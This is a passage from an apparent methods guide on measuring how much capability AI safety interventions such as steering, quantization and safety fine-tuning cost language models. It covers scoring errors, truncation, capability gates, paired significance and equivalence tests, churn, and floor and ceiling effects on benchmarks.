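Bhandari and Wade found that their scoring program missed some solutions that ended in a bare number. Correcting it changed 1,644 item scores, all from wrong to right. That is probably only 3% or 4% of the answers they had collected, but the error would have excluded one Llama run from the analysis. Under the old scoring, steering appeared to lower that run's score by more than 10 points at every strength they considered. With the correct scoring, the run passed. They could rescore the answers because they had saved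 every output. They reviewed each changed score beside the original text and the right answer, then applied the new rule to all the sentiment runs, including baselines.

Steering can itself cause format faults. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) steered models by rotating their activations within a plane, and tested each model at 36 angles around the circle. On a 100-problem version of GSM8K, they found that steered models often gave the correct answer in the wrong format, so their strict scores were well below their lenient ones. The lenient rule takes the last number in the text, so it can also misgrade a response if the model adds a remark containing another number after its answer.

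A method from research on self-correction can separate format faults from wrong answers. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, studied whether models improve their answers when they revise them. They divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The content part covers questions where the program could read both answers. It equals the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. The recovered part is the share of questions where the first answer was unreadable and the second was readable and correct. The lost part is minus the share where the first answer was correct and the second was unreadable. The algebra doesn't depend on self-correction, so it works equally well for answers from before and after an intervention.

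Suppose a model solves 160 of 200 problems before steering and 144 afterwards, a drop of 8 percentage points. Among the problems where both answers were readable, 10 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, a net loss of 4. Another 14 correct answers became unreadable, and 2 unreadable ones became readable and correct, a net loss of 12. Unreadable formatting therefore accounts for 6 of the 8 points.

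Chen and colleagues found that such faults could reverse a conclusion. Revision seemed to make models worse when the prompts tended to make answers reach the length limit before they were complete, but it seemed to make the same models better on the same tasks when the prompts were repaired. The part of the change due to the answers' content was small in both cases.

Some format losses may not be harmless, though. A model may fail to give a readable answer because it can no longer follow the problem, and the formula would count that as a format loss. Chen and colleagues tested this by forcing models to state a readable answer from reasoning they had already written. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content part. Most of the gap was therefore due to format, but some of it may not have been.

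### Token caps, endless loops and empty answers

Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model can write, mainly to save time. A model that reaches the cap stops mid-solution, usually before giving an answer, and the scoring program marks it wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how much the cap matters for Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

| Cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Solutions cut off |
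|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

Suppose a safety intervention made this model's solutions a third longer and did no other harm. The score would hardly move with a cap of 1,024 tokens, but it would fall sharply with a cap of 256, and the intervention would seem to have damaged the model's arithmetic. With the lower cap, an intervention that made solutions shorter would seem to have improved the model's arithmetic.

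Unequal truncation has ruined at least one experiment. In a pilot for *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of how models find and use related problems, the cap cut off 50% to 53% of answers when the model had extra context and 38.6% when it had none. The researchers discarded the pilot. In one condition, accuracy was 63.6% overall but 82.9% among complete answers. Raising the cap is safer than reporting only complete answers, which are disproportionately to easy problems because harder ones tend to need longer solutions.

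Truncation can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that fixed caps on response length had cut off 65% of MMLU responses. The scoring program failed to read 12.4% of answers from the smallest model and 5.4% from a 31-billion-parameter model, most of them truncated. The paper recommends a cap that cuts off fewer than 5% of responses. Similarly, in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of unreadable answers from 9.8% to 3.3%, so truncation is the first thing to check when a program can't find an answer.

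Raising the token cap doesn't help when a model never stops generating. Bhandari and Wade also tried to steer how long models reasoned. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards longer reasoning raised the typical length smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens, but at higher strengths outputs ran on towards the 2,048-token cap and then failed to end. When steered towards shorter reasoning, the four models shortened it by at most 12% to 30% before they abruptly began to return nothing. Some models had little margin between working normally and failing. Mistral-7B, for example, worked normally up to a strength of 4 in either direction and began to fail about one step beyond it.

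These failures had a large effect on the measured loss of capability. Length steering lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 8 points where fewer than 5% of outputs failed at the neighbouring strengths, and by 53 points where at least 30% failed. The 53-point drop mostly reflects model breakdown, so it is of little use for estimating how a modest change in length affects capability. It does confirm that GSM8K, unlike MMLU, can register last-token steering.

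Accuracy alone doesn't show why a model fails. A model could score 60% because it makes arithmetic mistakes, gets stuck repeating a sentence, or needs another hundred tokens to finish. In the first case it has lost ability, in the second it may need weaker steering, and in the third it needs a higher token cap. Researchers should count responses without a usable answer as wrong, since the user gets no answer, but report the rates of truncation, looping, empty output and unreadable answers beside the accuracy, separately for the baseline and the modified model.

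*GTA* (2026), a paper on solving graph problems, reports that 1.2% of outputs hit the length cap and that the program failed to read 0.8%. The accuracy gaps in question were 3.8 and 7.0 points, so truncation and unreadable answers are unlikely to explain them. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial exams, goes further and separates truncated answers, incomplete or badly formatted ones, and correct ones that the grader rejected.

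### Capability gates

Some researchers use a capability probe to decide whether they can interpret their other results. They set a pass mark in advance and exclude any version of the model that scores below it. This rule is called a capability gate.

A preregistered experiment from August 2026 studied whether quantization changes measures that may bear on a model's welfare, such as how often Qwen3-4B chose to leave an unpleasant conversation and how much frustration it expressed when a user kept rejecting its work. Because a badly damaged model might produce garbled text that a judge mistakes for distress, the researcher decided to exclude some quantized versions from the main analysis. A version would be excluded if more than 10% of its outputs were empty, repetitive or otherwise degenerate, or if its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was more than 1.5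 times that of the 16-bit original.

The 3-bit version failed both checks. Its perplexity was 511, against 18 for the original, and about a third of its outputs were degenerate. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions passed. Without these checks, the 3-bit results might have looked like strong evidence that compression distresses models.

The gate later wrongly excluded every version of a second model, SmolLM3, including the 16-bit original. The test repeated the same rejection at each turn, and the model reasonably repeated its answer, which the software counted as a loop. The researcher changed the rule so that a loop required the same answer to at least three different messages. The fault was easy to spot because the unmodified model had failed too, which is a good reason to run the baseline through every gate.

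The researcher also wrote 45 transcripts with known levels of distress as positive controls for the judge, another language model. The judge ranked them perfectly by frustration, but it scored every transcript 10 out of 10 for tone stability, even those where the tone broke down completely. Quantization would therefore have appeared to have no effect on tone stability, even if it had one.

Passing a gate shows only that a model isn't grossly broken. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B passed, and its average rate of leaving conversations hardly changed, but it behaved differently on 32% of the individual scenarios, compared with the roughly 13% that chance variation would explain. Passing a gate with such loose limits can't support a claim that an intervention doesn't reduce capability.

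### Choosing a mixed set of probes

No single benchmark covers all these kinds of damage, so a capability cost check needs several that test the model in different ways. At least one should require a long solution, so that steering is applied repeatedly and errors have time to accumulate. GSM8K does this, but strong models now solve nearly all of it and may lose some ability before they start to fail such easy problems. A harder test helps detect that loss. For example, SafeChain fine-tuning lowered s1.1-32B's score more on GPQA than on the easier MATH-500.

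MMLU in its original one-letter form is still useful alongside a long test because it helps diagnose a drop in score. Its answers don't have to be extracted from longer text, and the model can't reach the token limit before answering. If GSM8K falls while MMLU holds steady, the model may have kept its knowledge but lost the ability to reason at length, or it may be failing to finish its answers. The rate of unfinished answers should show which. This comparison is uninformative when the intervention barely acts during MMLU, as with last-token steering.

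Neither test reveals much about the quality of ordinary replies. Researchers can add a test of instruction following, such as IFEval, and some measure of the text itself. Vu and Nguyen ran six small benchmarks and also measured how well the unsteered model could predict the steered model's text. When they applied rotation to all activations, this second measure revealed unstable output from both of their 3-billion-parameter models. It can miss repetition, though, because a sentence repeated fifty times is very easy to predict, so researchers also need to check for loops.

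At least one probe should use the same chat template, system prompt and tools as the safety test. The damage from CounterSteer's defence appeared only when MMLU questions arrived as tool output, and a dozen more benchmarks in the ordinary format would probably not have shown it. Adding probes also has drawbacks. With six tests of 100 questions each, one score may well fall by several points by chance, and an average over all six can hide a serious loss on one. It is usually better to run three or four larger tests, each with its own positive control, and report every score.

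## How to show that a cost is small

When a benchmark can register damage and the score barely moves, researchers still have to work out how much ability the model could have lost. Finding no significant difference between the two scores doesn't show that the intervention did no harm, though many researchers conclude that it does. A significance test checks whether the result would be surprising if the intervention had no effect, and on a benchmark with few questions hardly any result would be.

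Suppose a model answers 100 problems before and after steering. After steering, 7 right answers become wrong and 3 wrong answers become right, so the score falls by 4 points. If steering made no difference, at least 7 of the 10 changes would be losses about 17% of the time, so the drop is not significant at the usual 5% level. But a true loss of 9 points would also fit these results, so the test does not show that the cost is small. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, makes the same point about medical studies, where failing to find a difference between two treatments does not show that they are equivalent. Treating a non-significant drop as proof of a small cost also rewards weak experiments, because researchers who use fewer questions are more likely to find no significant difference.

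A better approach is to decide how large a loss would matter and then show that the true loss is smaller. To do that well, researchers need to compare the model's answers question by question rather than compare two total scores.

### Comparing answers question by question

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. One version kept the original 16-bit weights but used an 8-bit format for attention, the part of the model that uses information from earlier tokens. The table sorts the questions by which version answered them correctly.

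| | 8-bit attention right | 8-bit attention wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 9,487 | 1,241 (lost) |
| **Original wrong** | 1,042 (gained) | 13,512 |

On about 23,000 questions the two versions were both right or both wrong, and these have no effect on the difference between the scores. The capability cost depends only on the lost and gained answers:

$$\text{capability cost} = \frac{\text{lost} - \text{gained}}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{churn} = \frac{\text{lost} + \text{gained}}{N}$$

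N is the number of questions. The cost here is 199 questions out of 25,282, or 0.79 percentage points, but the churn is 9.0%, so about one answer in eleven changed between right and wrong.

Churn also determines how precise the measured cost is. Give each question a value of 1 if the model lost it, −1 if the model gained it and 0 otherwise. The cost is the average of these values. Their squares are 1 wherever the result changed and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is the churn, and the variance of a single value is the churn minus the square of the cost. That square is usually tiny, which leaves a simple formula for the standard error:

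$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{churn}}{N}}$$

For the version with 8-bit attention, this gives 0.19 points. A common alternative treats the two runs as independent, as if each version had answered its own random set of questions, and adds the variances of the two scores. That gives 0.44 points, which is far too high. Much of the chance variation in a benchmark score comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Both versions answer the same questions, so an easy set raises both scores and barely changes the difference between them.

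Kübler and colleagues calculate that, at typical values of 50% accuracy and 10% churn, the independent formula overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2. A study that uses it may dismiss a real loss as noise. With 8-bit attention, the 95% interval for the capability loss is 0.4 to 1.2 points under the paired formula. Under the independent formula, it is −0.1 to 1.6 points, which includes zero.

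### Testing whether the model got worse

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results of this kind in 1947. Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version of it. If the change to the model has no effect on accuracy overall, each changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. With b lost answers and c gained ones, the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses:

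$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

In the steering example, ten answers changed and seven were losses. A fair coin gives at least seven heads in ten tosses 17% of the time. With 8-bit attention, 2,283 answers changed and 1,241 were losses. A fair coin would give at least that many heads in 2,283 tosses only about once in 60,000 tries, so the model almost certainly got slightly worse.

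Kübler and colleagues also made four changes that in theory should not have affected the model's answers. They reran the same command, switched to different software, used one graphics processor instead of eight, and moved to older hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers still changed between right and wrong. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding in a different order gives slightly different numbers, which can change which token the model picks. In the rerun, 328 of the 331 changes were on hard mathematics problems, probably because a long written solution gives a small difference more chances to grow. The test showed no significant loss in any of the four cases.

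With this many questions, the test can detect very small losses. It detected a drop of 0.29 points when Llama-3.3-70B used 8-bit attention (p = 0.025). It also detected a 39-point drop in a 4-bit copy of the same model. Kübler and colleagues suspect a software bug caused that drop, since the copy did much better when run in another program.

A check that uses several benchmarks needs a way to combine their results, and Kübler and colleagues use three. The pooled test adds up the lost and gained answers across all the benchmarks, which works best when the damage is widespread. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the clearest loss and calculates how often chance would produce a loss that clear on at least one benchmark. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values. They flag a version if any of the three gives a p-value below 5%, so the chance of a false alarm could in principle reach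 15%.

The choice of test mattered for an 8-bit copy of the 8B model. The copy scored only 0.11 points lower overall, and the pooled test was not significant (p = 0.21). But on GPQA it missed 17 questions that the original got right, and got right only 4 that the original missed, so the max-drop test was significant (p = 0.014). The copy may really be worse at science questions, or this may be a false alarm, since the study tested 17 versions.

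Questions on which the two versions agree add nothing to the test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing the ones that are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and got the same result every time on 5,604 of them. Removing these nearly halved the number of questions but kept 86% of the changes that 4-bit weights had caused. This shortcut is riskier for safety interventions, because the original model always gets some of the removed questions right, and a damaging intervention could make it fail those.

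### Testing whether the loss is small enough

McNemar's test can show that a model got worse, but not that it stayed the same. For that, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose an equivalence margin, m, which is the largest difference they will treat as negligible. The standard method then uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of m points or more and the other to rule out a gain of m points or more. If both are significant at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that the true change lies between −m and m.

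An easier way to get the same result is to calculate the 90% interval for the cost, which is the measured cost plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, and check whether all of it lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

Safety researchers often only need to show that the model did not get much worse, so only the upper end of the interval has to be below m. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes it as a one-sided equivalence test and notes that it needs fewer participants. The test suits a pass mark set as a maximum loss. A large unexpected gain should still be checked, because it may come from a change in how the model formats its answers.

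The next table shows the results of McNemar's test and the equivalence test for three of Kübler and colleagues' versions of the 8B model, using their counts, and for the steering example. Costs are in percentage points.

| Version | Cost | 90% interval | Significantly worse? | Within ±1? | Within ±2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | −0.04 | −0.35 to 0.26 | No | Yes | Yes |
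| 8-bit attention | 0.79 | 0.48 to 1.10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 1.37 to 2.10 | Yes | No | No |
| Steering, 100 problems | 4.00 | −1.2 to 9.2 | No | No | No |

The version with 8-bit attention is significantly worse than the original, but the loss is small enough that the two are equivalent within 2 points. Neither the FP8 version nor the steered model shows a significant loss, but the FP8 result rules out a loss of even half a point, while the steering result does not rule out a serious one. Reporting only "no significant difference" for both would hide this distinction.

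### Choosing the margin

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied how an AI reviewer's scores change when a newer version of the model replaces the old one. For several effects they failed to detect, they calculated the smallest margin their data would have passed. They call these figures exclusion bounds and do not claim equivalence, because the figures only rule out effects at least that large. They considered one bound, 0.43 standard deviations, too wide to be useful and treated that result as inconclusive.

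Choosing a margin takes judgement, because it should depend on how large a loss would change someone's decision about using the intervention. A developer might accept a loss of 3 points for a defence that stops most attacks, but not for one that adds little to existing defences. Singh uses a margin of 2 points for compressed language models. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), a preregistered study of vision models converted to run on small devices, uses 1 point. Bhandari and Wade set a 10-point limit when choosing steering strengths. That limit was reasonable for excluding badly damaged models, but staying within it would be poor evidence that steering is harmless.

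Small losses can also add up. If a developer applies five interventions in turn and each passes a check that allows a loss of up to 2 points, the final model could be almost 10 points worse than the original. Comparing the final model with the original, as well as the previous version, would reveal the total loss. A margin in points means little for a model that starts near the floor.

### How many questions a claim needs

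Researchers can work out in advance how many questions they will need. Take the one-sided claim that an intervention costs less than m points, and suppose that its true cost is zero. The claim passes if the measured cost plus 1.645 standard errors is below m. The measured cost varies by chance, but 80% of the time it will be no more than 0.842 standard errors above zero. The claim therefore has an 80% chance of passing if m is as large as these two amounts together, which is 2.486 standard errors before rounding. Putting in the formula for the standard error and solving for the number of questions gives

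$$n = \frac{(2.486)^2 \times \text{churn}}{m^2}$$

Singh collected churn figures from public records of compressed models, and the typical figure on GSM8K was 7.7%. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.077 / 0.02², or about 1,200 problems. With 200 problems, the smallest margin with the same chance of passing is 4.9 points. At the same churn, the smallest margin would be about 7 points for the 100 problems in the rotation steering paper and 2.2 points for the 1,000 in *The Assistant Axis*.

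This formula gives a lower chance of passing the two-sided test than the 80% Singh states, because the test can fail at either end of the interval. If the true difference is zero, the measured difference has to fall within 0.842 standard errors of zero, which happens only 60% of the time. Shieh splits the 20% chance of failure between the two ends, which raises the multiplier from 2.486 to 2.926 and the number of questions by almost 40%. For GSM8K with a margin of 2 points, that means about 1,650 problems. A sample of 200 supports a margin no tighter than ±5.7 points.

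The table gives the requirements for four tests with a margin of 2 points, based on Singh's typical churn figures and rounded to the nearest 50. The MMLU size is for the version Singh ran, which has slightly fewer questions than the original.

| Test | Typical churn | Needed to show a loss below 2 points | Needed to show a change within ±2 points | Questions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,200 | 1,650 | 1,319 |
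| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,150 | 3,000 | 14,042 |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 800 | 1,100 | 541 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 750 | 1,050 | 198 |

GSM8K is just large enough to support the one-sided claim. GPQA needs fewer questions than MMLU, even though it is harder, because compression changed fewer of its results. But the version of GPQA used in the safety studies above is much too small. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed, so showing that an intervention lowers the score by less than 1 point normally takes more questions than GSM8K has, though the full MMLU test has enough.

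These numbers are minimums. If an intervention lowers the true score by 1 point, that drop is only 1 point inside a 2-point margin, so researchers again need four times as many questions. They also need more questions when churn is higher. Churn was about 20% or more in a quarter of Singh's GSM8K comparisons, and at that level researchers need over 3,000 problems to support a claim with a 2-point margin.

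The safety training in *ShallowDefend* lowered Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by 0.54 points, and whether it would pass a one-sided test with a 2-point margin depends on the churn. If the churn were 7.7%, the upper end of the 90% interval would be 1.8 points, and the training would pass. If it were 20%, the upper end would be 2.6 points, and the training would fail. We can't work out the churn from the two scores alone.

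### What churn reveals about published claims

Singh made 1,707 paired comparisons between compressed models and their originals, covering models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong after compression and 34 went from wrong to right.

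About 70% of the comparisons neither showed a significant difference nor established that the change was within 2 points. This is not very surprising, since many of them cover a single MMLU subject with few questions. But someone who looked up one of these results usually couldn't tell whether compression had done any harm.

Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model was as good, or nearly as good, as its original. The audit covered research papers, official descriptions of released models and software companies' documentation. Sixteen claims met its criteria, and none stated a margin in advance. Ten described the loss only in words, such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number that came from the results. None of the sources released the individual answers for the tests behind its claim, so no outsider could repeat the paired analysis.

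The claims may still be right. For eleven of them, Singh had enough information to estimate how many questions a 2-point margin required. Ten had used enough, and whether the eleventh had depends on the churn assumed. Since the evaluations were mostly large enough, properly supporting the claims would have taken little extra work. Singh proposes that anyone making such a claim state a margin in advance, run a paired equivalence test, report churn beside the change in score, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the individual answers.

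All of this evidence comes from compression, but the statistics apply equally to safety interventions. They require only a right or wrong mark on each question for two versions of a model, whether rounding, fine-tuning or steering produced the second version. Singh recommends the same standard for any two models similar enough to be worth comparing.

The churn figures may not apply to safety training, which can change how a model writes and reasons and so could change many more answers than compression does. Researchers should measure churn in a pilot with their own intervention before deciding how many questions to use. They should also run the baseline twice to learn how much churn occurs without any intervention. If the model chooses its tokens partly at random, as many do in normal use, this churn may be well above the 1.3% that Kübler and colleagues found in their rerun.

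A paired test also treats the modified model as fixed, so it accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in the training. Singh found this problem when comparing GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods of 4-bit quantization that use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Drawing a different sample from the same source changed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 comparisons. On MMLU, the choice of sample caused 1.6 to 5.9 times as much variation in accuracy as the choice of questions.

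Safety fine-tuning involves random choices too, such as the order of the training examples. A paired test can show that a particular fine-tuned model lost less than 2 points, which is enough for a developer who plans to release that model. To claim that the training method lowers scores by less than 2 points, researchers need to train several models and compare them.

### Does churn itself show damage?

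Researchers disagree about whether high churn is a sign of damage when accuracy stays the same. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that it is. They tested six ways of quantizing models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but churn, which they call "flips", reached 13.6%.

Gains and losses nearly cancel because wrong answers change more often than right ones. This offsets the fact that, on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a change to a wrong answer has only about one chance in three of making it right. Dutta and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices, which is smaller when the model is wrong. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the gap averaged 76 percentage points for right answers and 43 for wrong ones. Quantizing the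 model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Dutta and colleagues give two reasons to count churn as damage. First, a compressed model is supposed to replace the original, so users may object if it behaves differently, even if it is right just as often. Second, models with many flips did significantly worse on MT-Bench, even though their multiple-choice accuracy had held up. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade a model's free-form replies in two-turn conversations.

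Kübler and colleagues reply that churn occurs even when the model is unchanged, so there is no natural level above which it indicates damage. They also object to treating any change below 2 points as negligible, since a paired test can often show that such a loss is real. In their results, the FP8 version of the 8B model had 8.7% churn and no measurable loss, while the version with 8-bit attention had 9.0% churn and a clear loss. A rule based on churn would have treated the two almost identically.

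Other recent results mostly support Kübler and colleagues. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.4% of its judgements, 94 in one direction and 96 in the other, so its accuracy stayed almost the same. The paper also found that in related models that score each answer separately, quantization acts much like random noise added to the gap between the two scores, so near-ties are the judgements most likely to change.

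Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, compared 28 quantized copies of one model and 41 of another with their 16-bit originals. They measured how far each copy's next-token predictions had moved from the original's. Across all copies, those that had moved further tended to score worse on benchmarks, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among copies that had stayed close to the original, the correlation was zero for one model and a non-significant −0.24 for the other. In that group, distance from the original still predicted how many answers changed, but not whether the changes were gains or losses.

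Someone who wants to know whether a model lost ability should therefore look at the net loss and its interval, not at churn alone. The MT-Bench result is a good reason to test free-form writing as well. Churn also matters when people depend on individual decisions. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model made 1,000 decisions differently from the original. The number of correct decisions changed by only six, but 436 decisions got worse. If a company switched to such a copy to screen requests, its error rate would barely change, but hundreds of people would get a wrong decision where the original would have given a right one.

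Churn can also show whether the intervention affected the test at all. If an intervention changes no more answers than a rerun of the baseline does, the benchmark may not have tested it. Ma and colleagues' safety instructions never entered their benchmark prompts, and churn of zero on every benchmark would have been a strong hint of this.

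## What a baseline near the floor can show

A benchmark score can fall only as far as the distance between the baseline and the floor:

$$\text{largest visible drop} = s_{\text{baseline}} - s_{\text{floor}}$$

When the baseline score is close to the floor, the measured capability cost will be small whatever the intervention did to the model, because even a total loss of ability may lower the score by only a few points. Careful statistics don't solve this problem, because they only estimate how far the score fell.

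Suppose a small model solves 53 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems (4%) before an intervention and none afterward. The measured drop is 4.0 percentage points, with a 90% interval of about 3.1 to 4.9. Researchers who had declared an equivalence margin of 5 points could correctly report that the two versions are equivalent within that margin, even though the model lost all of its measured ability on the benchmark.

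On a sample of 200 problems, the same model would solve about 8. If it lost half of those and gained none, McNemar's test would give a one-sided p-value of (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level. The 2-point loss would also pass the equivalence test at 5 points, so both results would look reassuring even though the model had lost half of what it could do.

Researchers can instead set the margin as a share of the distance to the floor, but then they need many more questions. Showing that the 4% model kept at least nine-tenths of its score requires a margin of 0.4 points. Even with churn of only 2%, the sample-size formula for a one-sided claim gives about 7,700 problems, nearly six times the number in the GSM8K test set.

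### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, part of the score comes from luck. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With four options, its expected score p is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A model that scores 30% on MMLU has a k, or skill above chance, of 6.7%. If its score falls to 27%, k falls to 2.7%, a loss of 60%. The same three-point drop from 80% to 77% reduces k by about 5%. Both models would pass a check that allows a loss of up to three points.

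The assumption about guessing is crude, since a model that can rule out two of the options will score above chance even when it can't identify the right answer. Reading k as a rescaled score is safer than reading it as the share of questions the model can answer without guessing.

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes the same correction for a public leaderboard, where a raw score of 60% on GPQA becomes 46.67%. The leaderboard sets any score below chance to zero. In a capability cost check, this would bias the average upward, because unlucky guessing could no longer offset lucky guessing. A model that guessed on all 198 GPQA questions would show an average skill of 1.6% instead of zero.

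The correction also needs the right chance level. MMLU-Pro is supposed to have ten options per question, but about 17% of its questions have between three and nine, as forum user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*. Chance is therefore between 10.2% and 14.0%, depending on how many options those questions have.

Even on MMLU, where every question has four options, a model with none of the tested knowledge can score above or below 25% if it favours one letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) gives the distribution of correct answers as 22.9% A, 24.7% B, 25.5% C and 26.9% D. If an intervention switched such a model from always answering D to always answering A, its score would fall by 4 points with no loss of knowledge. On the social science questions, where D is correct 31.1% of the time, always answering D would score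 6 points above chance.

In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) reduced most of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B to three possible values, retrained it briefly and called the result Cloe. Cloe scored 22.97% on MMLU and chose A on 13,852 of the 14,042 questions.

The floor can be much higher when one answer is more common than the others. On CoLA, a yes-or-no test of whether sentences are grammatical, Cloe gave the same answer every time and scored 65.7%. Malik and colleagues therefore required a model to beat both chance and the score from always giving the most common answer by two standard errors. They also required its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class of question, to beat chance by two standard errors. A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy equal to chance.

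Some metrics have no obvious chance level, so researchers have to measure it. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares the steps that AI agents take when they receive the same task in different languages. To find out how similar two records of these steps would look by chance, the researchers shuffled them so that each pair came from different tasks. The similarity was still about 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents seemed to keep 71% to 73% of their consistency when the language changed, but this fell to 15% to 18% after correction for chance similarity.

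### Points, percentages and log-odds

Researchers can report a loss in points, as a share of the baseline score, or in log-odds. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The table compares the three measures for a test such as GSM8K, whose floor is about zero.

| Fall in score | Points lost | Share of score lost | Log-odds lost | Growth in wrong answers |
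|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 97% | 2 | 2% | 1.12 | 3.0 times |
| 90% to 80% | 10 | 11% | 0.81 | 2.0 times |
| 55% to 45% | 10 | 18% | 0.40 | 1.2 times |
| 12% to 2% | 10 | 83% | 1.90 | 1.1 times |
| 4% to 0% | 4 | 100% | infinite | 1.04 times |

Losses reported in percentage points are easy to understand and have well-behaved confidence intervals, but they look small when the baseline is near either end of the scale. Reporting a loss as a percentage of the baseline score shows how serious it is near the floor, but this measure is very noisy there. For the model that solves 8 of 200 problems, a chance difference of two problems is 25% of the score.

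The case for log-odds comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies one of its standard models to language models. The probability P that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The log-odds of P is a(θ − b). A given loss of ability therefore lowers the log-odds by the same amount on an easy question as on a hard one with the same a, although it may barely change the percentage on either. By this measure, a fall from 99% to 97% is as large as one from 55% to 29%.

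Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and near those extremes a single question can change them a lot. They also aren't corrected for guessing. A fall from 30% to 25% on MMLU removes a model's entire advantage over chance, yet it lowers the log-odds by only 0.25, less than a fall from 55% to 45%.

Malik and colleagues' results show how widely percentages can vary near the floor. They divided Cloe's score on each test by the original model's and called the result "retention". On GSM8K, the original model scored 4.0% and Cloe 2.0%, a retention of 50%. On MMLU, scored by a different method from the one above, the original model got 27.0% and Cloe 27.3%, a retention of 101%. On one test of logical entailment, the original model scored 8.9% and Cloe 48.2%, a retention of 540%. Malik and colleagues left all three out of their main average, which covers the ten tests on which Cloe passed their checks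 against guessing.

The main average, 77.1%, still overstates how much Cloe retained. It uses raw scores, which include marks Cloe would have earned by guessing. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the original scored 88.0% and Cloe 59.3%, a retention of 67%. After correcting for a chance level of 50%, Cloe kept only 24% of the original's skill. The average also leaves out tests on which Cloe lost all of the original's skill, because Cloe could not pass the checks there. For example, on the harder of two sets of school science questions, the original scored 38.5% and Cloe 27.1%, close to chance. A capability cost check should apply such checks to the baseline and keep every test the baseline passes.

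For most purposes, it is best to report both raw scores, the number of questions and the loss in points. When the baseline is well above the floor, it is usually best to add the share of above-chance skill lost.

A baseline near the ceiling mainly hides gains, because a model that scores 98% has room to fall but almost none to improve. It also makes losses look small. Malandrino found that compressing Qwen3-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 4.6 points, from a baseline of 93%, and its MMLU score by 5.5 points, from 75%. The drop was slightly smaller on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, but the number of wrong answers grew by 69% there and by only 22% on MMLU.

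An average that includes questions on which a model scores near the ceiling can almost hide a large loss. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, tested whether models could report the latest value of a fact, such as a person's mood, after a series of updates. With up to 32 updates, Qwen2.5-7B scored at least 96% in both 16-bit and 4-bit form. With 64 updates, the 16-bit version scored 81.0% and the 4-bit version 68.3%. A summary score averaged over all the numbers of updates was only 1.8% lower for the 4-bit version.

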